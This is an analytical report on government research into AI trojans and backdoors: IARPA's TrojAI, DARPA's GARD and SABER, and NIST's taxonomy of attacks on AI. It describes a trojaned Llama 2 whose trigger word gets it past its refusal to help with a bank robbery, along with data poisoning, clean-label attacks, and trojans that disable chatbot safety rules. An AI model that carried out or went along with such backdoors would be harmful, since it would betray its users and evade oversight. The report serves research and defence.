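Tao and colleagues see a greater danger. They describe natural backdoors as just as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both equally. The two studies are hard to compare because Tao and colleagues looked for counterparts to 20 types of attack, while the evaluators tested one type, on models that already had some adversarial training. An attacker who can choose among 20 kinds of weakness is more likely to find a strong one.

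### A soccer field on a military base

A natural trigger can also be an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues describe a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schoolyards in its training pictures often have a soccer field nearby, and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An opponent who works this out can build a soccer field on a base, and the model may then label the base a school.

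The evaluators proposed a way to search for such weaknesses. They take one class of object, such as military facilities, and one property of the pictures that has nothing to do with the class, such as the time of day. They divide the pictures into two groups by that property and compare the model's error rates, p and p′, in the two groups:

z = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in the two groups, and p\* is the error rate for both groups combined. A z-score far from zero means the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

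They tried this on a vision transformer trained on Functional Map of the World, a public collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories. The model chose the right category 67 percent of the time. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 gave a z-score of −14.3 compared with the rest of the day. Pictures from five adjacent map zones, which run from 30 to 60 degrees east and include most of the Middle East, gave a z-score of −15.5. The model made fewer errors on military facilities inside those zones than outside.

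These scores are less dramatic than they appear. A z-score measures how certain a difference is, so it moves further from zero as the number of pictures grows, even if the difference stays the same. Error rates of 30 and 35 percent give a z-score of −5.3 with 5,000 pictures in each group and −16.9 with 50,000. The evaluators also tried many time windows and groups of zones and reported the most extreme result for each property, which makes large scores more likely.

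An attacker also has to be able to control the property. The owner of a military base cannot move it to another longitude, and the satellite's operator decides when it takes pictures. The soccer field is a better example of an exploitable weakness, but it was a thought experiment, and the evaluators did not test such objects on the satellite model.

### The language model study

Reese and colleagues also have a section on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments used models with planted trojans. They present it as a first step, saying that researchers had hardly studied natural trojans in language models.

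The study measured attention, the mechanism in a language model that sets how much each token draws on itself and the tokens before it. For each token, these amounts add up to 1. The evaluators averaged them over the whole model to calculate the share of attention each word in a text received.

The first model was a trojaned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that the organizers of a 2024 academic competition had given competitors as a target. Its trigger was the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the trigger followed the request. A large share of the model's attention went to the trigger, which the evaluators interpret as a sign that the answer depended on it.

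Part of that share comes from the trigger's length. The model splits the word into seven tokens, and the evaluators added up the attention that all seven received. If a text had 20 tokens and attention were spread evenly, a seven-token trigger would get 35 percent of the attention even if it had no special importance. The evaluators acknowledge this effect. They tested only one question, with and without the trigger.

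Their second test had a better control. They compared a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with two trojaned versions, one that gave condescending answers in response to the word "thick" and one that did so in response to "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. Since all three models received the same prompts, the length of the word cannot explain this. But the test used only five prompts for each trigger, and the evaluators had to know the trigger to make the measurement. Neither test shows how often clean language models have natural trojans or cause false alarms.

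### The incidents in the threat chapter

The threat chapter presents cases as early indicators rather than as confirmed trojans. It describes most of the publicly known attacks as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts at poisoning.

| Case | What happened | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that resembled the original's | No secret trigger, but a false answer on one subject |
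| Malicious files in repositories | Uploaders hid code in model files | No |
| Gmail's spam filter | Attackers tried to change what the filter accepts | No |
| SAP and Hugging Face | Researchers at the security company Wiz broke into shared AI systems | No |
| ByteDance | An intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model | None reported |
| Tesla, Google and Yahoo | Employees allegedly stole code or trade secrets | No |

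PoisonGPT comes closest to a trojan, because its makers changed the model's weights so that it gave a false answer on a chosen subject and otherwise worked normally. They did this to demonstrate the risk.

The malicious files were real attacks, or at least practice for them. Nine of the 14 that *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* found opened a network connection to another computer. Others did harmless things, such as listing the files in a folder or printing a boast, which suggested that the people who made them were experimenting. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a more serious case, a model containing a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker give it commands. The researchers reported the model to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days. In all these cases,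 the danger lay in the code packaged with the model, and the weights could have been sound.

The attacks on Gmail's filter targeted what a model learns, so they are data poisoning in the broad sense. But they aimed to make the filter gradually worse at recognizing spam, which its owner can notice because more spam gets through. A trojan would let through messages containing the trigger and leave the filter's performance on other messages unchanged.

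Wiz's break-ins show that an attacker could have altered models, but they are not evidence that anyone did. In SAP's service, badly configured software repositories and insecure default settings let the researchers gain wider privileges and move between customers' systems. They reported the flaws to SAP.

The ByteDance case is the only one in which an insider reportedly interfered with a model's training. The few known details come from a Chinese news outlet, cited by Reuters, that reported manipulated code and unauthorized changes. Reese and colleagues concede that many of their other insider cases were thefts of intellectual property. They include these cases because an employee who can copy a model's code or weights may also be able to change them.

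### "Real and strategic"

The executive summary nevertheless describes the danger under the heading "The Threat is Real and Strategic". It claims that attackers can put trojans into models in several ways, that a compromised model could harm national security, and that no organization can fully check the public data and models it relies on.

The program's own work firmly supports the first claim, since its evaluators planted thousands of trojans in nearly every kind of model they tried. The third also has good support, from Wiz's break-ins and from research on buying expired web addresses that supply training data. The second depends on what agencies use AI for, and the summary gives no example of such harm. All three could be true even if no one has ever used a trojan against a real target. "Real" is accurate if it means that the attack works, but a reader of the summary alone could easily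 take it to mean that attacks are happening, because the qualification that hidden triggers have not appeared in the wild comes some 20 pages later.

Reese and colleagues argue that the lack of cases should not reassure anyone, because the incentives for attackers "will only increase over time". AI is spreading into critical infrastructure, finance and defense, so a successful trojan will be worth more. Developers are also replacing hand-written rules with models that learn from data, as they did with spam filters. This gives the people who control the data some of the power that used to belong to the people who wrote the code. Reese and colleagues also expect AI to attract criminals as more money flows into it.

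This argument is plausible but incomplete, because an attacker also compares a trojan with the alternatives. An attacker who can persuade a victim to download a model file can hide a reverse shell in it and take control of the computer without waiting for a trigger. If the goal is only to fool a classifier, the attacker may be able to find a natural weakness in it, which requires no access to the supply chain. These easier methods probably help explain why criminals have not needed trojans, and they will also become more rewarding as AI spreads.

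A trojan makes more sense for an attacker who needs one particular wrong decision at a chosen moment and can wait years for it. One example is an intelligence service that wants another country's surveillance system to classify its soldiers as civilians. It would have good reason to plant the trojan through a contractor that supplies the system and to use the trigger sparingly. A search of public repositories would not find that trojan, however many models it covered.

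## What other government bodies said and did about model backdoors

A trojan that reaches a surveillance system through a contractor would threaten the US military as much as the intelligence agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, opened a program on attacks against AI in the same month that IARPA briefed TrojAI's bidders. It opened another in 2025. NIST, which led TrojAI's testing, also publishes a catalog of attacks on AI and defenses against them. The two DARPA programs and the NIST catalog all cover data poisoning, but none focuses mainly on inspecting finished models.

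### GARD and the altered stop sign

DARPA held a proposers' day for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) on February 6, 2019, 20 days before TrojAI's. Like IARPA, DARPA (2019) used a stop sign as an example. Visual changes to the sign made a self-driving car's model read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would have read it correctly. IARPA's yellow square works because someone has poisoned the training data, whereas DARPA's attacker only has to find a change that fools a model nobody has tampered with.

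In its 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for defenses against attacks that make a model misbehave by manipulating its inputs. These attacks included dataset poisoning, so teams could work on trojans planted that way. A trojan that a supplier wrote directly into the weights did not fit the program's focus. Teams could address poisoning, attacks on a model in use, or both, so a team could win a contract without working on poisoning.

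Most of the attackers DARPA considered have less access than a hostile supplier. Some know the whole network and its weights, but others can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a blind attack, the attacker can't query the model at all, so they have to develop the attack elsewhere and hope it transfers to the target. DARPA thought blind attacks were important because they defeat any defense that relies on keeping the model secret.

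DARPA described a field that was growing pessimistic because new attacks kept getting past each defense. It called adversarial training promising but slow, and said it protects only against changes measured in one chosen way. For example, a model trained to withstand changes of up to 3 percent in each pixel's brightness may still fail when a sticker covers 2 percent of the picture, because the sticker changes those pixels by far more than 3 percent. DARPA wanted defenses that would work against whole categories of attack. TrojAI's teams faced a similar problem when the evaluators moved from polygons to color filters.

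Like TrojAI, GARD barred its research teams from developing new attacks. DARPA relied on published attacks, including any that appeared during the program's four years. This made the tests orderly, but according to the solicitation, nobody had yet published an attack on an audio model that worked through physical sound. The audio teams would therefore have had no such attack to defend against until someone outside the program produced one.

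TrojAI focused on inspecting models before deployment, whereas DARPA expected some GARD defenses to work in real time. It suggested that a system that detected an attack could stop accepting input. This helps an owner who has already installed a trojaned model, provided the defense detects the trigger when it arrives.

DARPA (2021) announced in December of that year that it was releasing GARD's test platform, datasets and tools to the public. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, lists four of them:

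- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for defending and evaluating models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how physical patches fool object detectors
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, which represent common approaches to building defenses

TrojAI's main public product was its collection of models. Researchers studying trojans need examples of trojaned models, which take far more computing power to produce than pictures with patches on them.

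### SABER and the attacker on the battlefield

Six years after GARD's solicitation, DARPA still did not know how well such attacks would work in combat. Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who managed its new SABER program, told prospective bidders that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield were unknown (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). According to a DARPA article, most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could examine the AI's inner workings.

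SABER's answer was to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the program's web page, the targets are autonomous ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Bastian's slides show eight places where an attacker could interfere:

1. The surroundings in which the military collects its training data
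2. The sensors
3. The feed that carries sensor readings into storage
4. The database, where an intruder can poison the data
5. The model itself
6. The feed that supplies the model while it is in use
7. The model's answers, which can reveal how it works or what data it learned from
8. The scene in front of the system, where an attacker can place a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch

An attacker could plant a trojan by altering the surroundings, the stored data or the model, then activate it by placing the trigger in the scene. Altering the surroundings is the most interesting route because it requires no hostile supplier or break-in. Suppose an army trains its classifiers on footage from its own drones. An opponent could paint an unusual mark on inflatable decoy tanks and let the drones film them. Analysts who recognized the decoys would label them correctly, and the model might learn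 that the mark means "decoy". The opponent could later paint the mark on real tanks. Checks on the contractor would not reveal this clean-label attack, because no one in the supply chain would have done anything wrong.

Bastian planned two exercises over 24 months, each lasting nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that finds its own way across difficult terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The program measures the red team's effectiveness, R, as:

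R = 1 / (θ₁ · P + θ₂ · T + θ₃ · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled to be comparable. The three weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each term matters. An effective attack makes R large because it leaves the system with little of its normal performance and takes little time and cost to produce. The targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are 10, 20 and 40 percent above the first.

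Whether a trojan looks worth the effort could depend on the weights. For example, a patch might halve the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), with T and C both at 0.2. A trojan might nearly stop the vehicle (P = 0.1), but with T at 0.8 and C at 0.6. With equal weights, the patch scores 3.3 and the trojan 2.0. If performance has a weight of 0.8 and the other terms 0.1 each, the patch scores 2.3 and the trojan 4.5. TrojAI never compared trojans with other attacks in this way.

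The formula is less clear for the drone. Bastian's slide defines P for that exercise as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this would make R fall as the red team caused more failures. He presumably meant to use the success rate under attack instead of the failure rate.

One bidder asked DARPA whether the teams that owned the vehicles would retrain their models on data the red team had poisoned. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would test poisoned data pipelines, but it made no guarantee about retraining. Without retraining, poisoned data cannot plant a trojan. The red team would then have to alter the model directly or use attacks that work on an untampered model, so SABER could end with good evidence about adversarial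 patches and little about trojans.

In other answers, DARPA said it wanted vulnerability assessment and was "not interested in defense", although it expected to share findings with the systems' owners. The program excluded language models and other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DARPA also planned to vary how much the red team knew about its target, from full access to almost none, and to experiment with how stealthy an attack was.

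In a one-line answer to a bidder's question, DARPA also said that ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones were within scope, though the program's stated purpose remained assessing US systems. A method for planting a trojan in a friendly vehicle would be useful against a hostile one, so military interest in model backdoors need not be purely defensive.

### NIST's taxonomy and the cases it counts as real

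On March 20, 2025, eight days after Bastian's briefing, NIST approved a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that people have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, and that the attacks are steadily growing in sophistication and impact. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bastian, because he was discussing military operations, while the taxonomy also covers public internet services and civilian products. Evidence of real attacks on chatbots, for example, doesn't show whether a patch would stop an armored vehicle in the rain.

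Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about poisoning. They write that attackers need control over part of the training process, which makes poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world". They then give three documented cases. Gmail's spam filter, which Reese and colleagues also mention, is one. The others are:

- Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned it through their conversations, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day.
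- VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Someone submitted many similar samples from one family of ransomware, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

As Vassilev and colleagues describe the three attacks, each exploited a system that kept learning from new data after its release, and none involved a hidden trigger. TrojAI's inspection takes place between delivery and deployment, so it would have come too early to catch any of them. A buyer who lets a malware classifier learn from new files would need to inspect it again after each update.

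The taxonomy also describes an attacker who is a participant in training rather than a supplier or an intruder. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. A participant can send changes that plant a trojan. The combined model usually loses the trojan if the attacker stops taking part, but it lasts longer if the attacker puts it in parameters that the main task rarely uses. This resembles the spare-capacity argument that TrojAI's researchers made about large networks.

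Vassilev and colleagues take poisoning more seriously for generative AI. They write that such attacks "may be practical" because an attacker needs to control only a relatively small portion of the data. They cite an estimate that efficiently training a model with 520 billion parameters could take 11 trillion tokens of text. Developers collect this text from many sources, so an attacker could poison some of it by, for example, buying expired web addresses. Later stages of training can be vulnerable too, because developers may gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people. A trojan planted this way could let a single word disable a chatbot's safety rules, or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code.

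The two assessments imply different risks for a government buyer. Most of TrojAI's models were predictive, such as image and text classifiers, which an agency might order from a contractor with its own data. By NIST's reasoning, an outsider would have trouble poisoning such a model, so the contractor is the main concern. With a model trained on internet text, an outsider has a realistic chance of poisoning it even if the developer is honest.

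### What NIST recommends in place of a reliable detector

The taxonomy covers defenses at every stage, including the kind of detectors TrojAI funded. Vassilev and colleagues find weaknesses in the main types of detector. Methods that reconstruct a trigger generally assume a fixed pattern, so triggers that depend on meaning or spread across the whole input could defeat them. A classifier that learns to recognize trojaned models needs thousands of example models, which take a lot of computing power to train. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. That result helps explain why natural weaknesses in clean models kept interfering with TrojAI's detectors.

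Some defenses offer a guarantee instead of a probability, but only to whoever trains the model. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate groups and trains a model on each. Suppose a developer splits 100,000 pictures into 100 groups, and the 100 resulting models vote on each new picture. Ten poisoned pictures can influence at most ten models. If 80 models vote for "stop sign" and 20 for "speed limit sign", changing ten votes still leaves a majority of 70 to 30. However, each model learns from only 1 percent of the data, so it will probably be less accurate. A hostile supplier could also skip the procedure and claim to have followed it.

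Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web data provide a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can recompute the hash after downloading to check that the file hasn't changed since it was published. This would detect a file replaced by an attacker who bought an expired web address, but not poisoned data that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash. Filtering can remove some poisoned examples, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding them in a very large collection may be very difficult.

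Their most useful advice for a buyer is to treat every model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit the harm if an attacker controls the model's output. This doesn't require finding the trojan. They cite the *Machine Learning Principles* of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for this approach. In IARPA's example of a classifier that labels soldiers as civilians, the designer could require a person or an independent sensor to confirm the label before anyone acts on it.

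The soldier example also shows the drawbacks of this advice. If a person must confirm every label, the agency loses much of the speed it wanted from the AI. A second classifier might contain the same trojan if it came from the same supplier or started from the same public model. But the approach also protects against natural weaknesses and ordinary errors, and unlike TrojAI's detectors, it does not require the model's weights.

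NIST states that the guidance in its taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because that depends on the application. An agency that follows the taxonomy closely would still have to decide for itself whether, for example, a 10 percent chance of a trojan is too high.

### How the four positions compare

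| Program or document | Attacker | Point of defense | Status of the threat | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2019–2026 | Hostile, compromised or careless supplier, or anyone who can poison its data | Finished model, before deployment | Nascent, with no known attack in the wild | None; advice to organizations |
| GARD, from 2019 | Someone who manipulates inputs during training or use | Training methods and the running system | Shown in research, mostly on digital images | None; research funding |
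| SABER, from 2025 | Opponent who can reach the surroundings, sensors, data or model | None; tests working systems for weaknesses | Not shown in military operations | None; research funding |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Outsiders, participants in training, suppliers and users | Every stage | Poisoning difficult but documented; possibly practical for generative AI | None; voluntary guidance |

The four agree that poisoning can work, and none of them reports a hostile actor activating a trojan in a real system. They disagree mainly about what a government should do before that happens. IARPA paid for detectors because it expected agencies to receive models they could not trace. DARPA's newer program, SABER, aims to measure the size of the danger first. If its red team found that trojans rarely work amid mud, motion and changing light, the military might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

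TrojAI seems to differ most from the other government efforts in that IARPA wanted to give buyers grounds to reject a model before deploying it. NIST's untrusted-component approach allows a buyer to deploy a model that may contain a trojan, and GARD's real-time defenses assume that the system is already running. An attack is easiest to stop before deployment, but this requires a detector with few false alarms and someone with the authority to refuse delivery.

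### What officials claimed for TrojAI

Near the end of the program, TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that it had achieved a "massive scientific impact". He mainly cited the little more than 150 publications that the research and test teams had produced. He also said that the program's data had become something of a standard in research on poisoning attacks. As an example, he said the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body outside the program, had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning models and had presented the work at a Black Hat conference.

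The program produced many publications, but IARPA had paid most of the researchers who wrote them. The British example is better evidence of influence because the institute chose the data for its own purposes. The example also fits the program's experience with outsiders, who used the published models but entered the leaderboard less often than IARPA had hoped. Downloading a dataset takes much less effort than preparing a detector for NIST's server.

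Reese gave no example of an agency using a detector to accept or reject a model. He hoped an organization would act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, after the American company that tests electrical goods for safety, so that the government could assess models offered by industry. He also imagined antivirus software for models already in use, and said that some of the teams might start companies. In the final report, Reese and colleagues turn the Underwriters Lab idea into a recommendation that organizations set up a red team or a certification body to test models before they go into critical systems.

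Official descriptions of the threat became stronger as the program ended. In a fact sheet revised in November 2024, IARPA still called research on trojans "nascent" and described most attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown", although several teams had by then reached near-perfect scores in some rounds. The final report credits the program with helping to turn trojans from "an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern". In their conclusions, Reese and colleagues warn that a trojan in an energy system could cause catastrophic power outages and that one on the battlefield could lead to deaths.

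These cases are hypothetical. Reese said in the interview that trojans were a nascent threat when the program started in 2020, and suggested that they would become more real as AI spread. He worried that someone might put a freely available model into critical infrastructure without checking it. The fact sheet's claim about undetectable attacks is hard to reconcile with the program's results. IARPA may have meant attacks beyond the types it had tested, or the claim may be an old sentence left in a revised document.

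### What the design of the programs suggests

GARD had a four-year plan from the start, with phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. TrojAI was originally planned for one year, with an optional second. IARPA may have seen trojans as a narrower problem, or may have doubted that anyone could detect them, though a program's plan is less direct evidence of an agency's priorities than a statement. IARPA's decision to extend TrojAI in 2022 is stronger evidence of interest, because by then it had two years of results to judge by.

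The first phase had produced working detectors for images and text, and agencies were also interested in autonomous machines and network security. Those were sufficient reasons to extend the program, so the extension does not show that IARPA had learned of an attack.

The program also put heavy effort into measurement. The final report lists 36 authors from the test and evaluation organizations and 33 from the research teams. These counts are a rough guide to staffing, since some people work on a program for only a few months, but they suggest that IARPA put a large share of the effort into building models and checking claims. A sponsor that wanted to field a tool quickly would probably have put more into engineering one good detector.

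SABER is also more secretive than TrojAI. TrojAI published its models and scores and encouraged its teams to release their code, while SABER requires a Secret clearance for its exercises and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. This is probably because SABER attacks particular vehicles and drones the military may soon use, whereas TrojAI's street sign classifiers weren't part of any real system. If so, less about backdoors will be made public as the research gets closer to real weapons. SIGNAL Media reported that even TrojAI's final report might not be released to the public.

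Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI "is ending too soon", but that other DARPA and IARPA programs, which they do not name, are looking to continue its work. SABER partly fits that description, since it started soon after TrojAI's last rounds and covers poisoned data, altered models and backdoor triggers. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes SABER's teams as already developing tools to find weaknesses in AI systems.

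SABER continues little of TrojAI's unfinished work. It develops no detectors or repair methods, and it excludes language models, which Reese and colleagues considered the most urgent problem. A buyer who wants to check a large language model for trojans would have to look to one of the other successors or to researchers outside the government.
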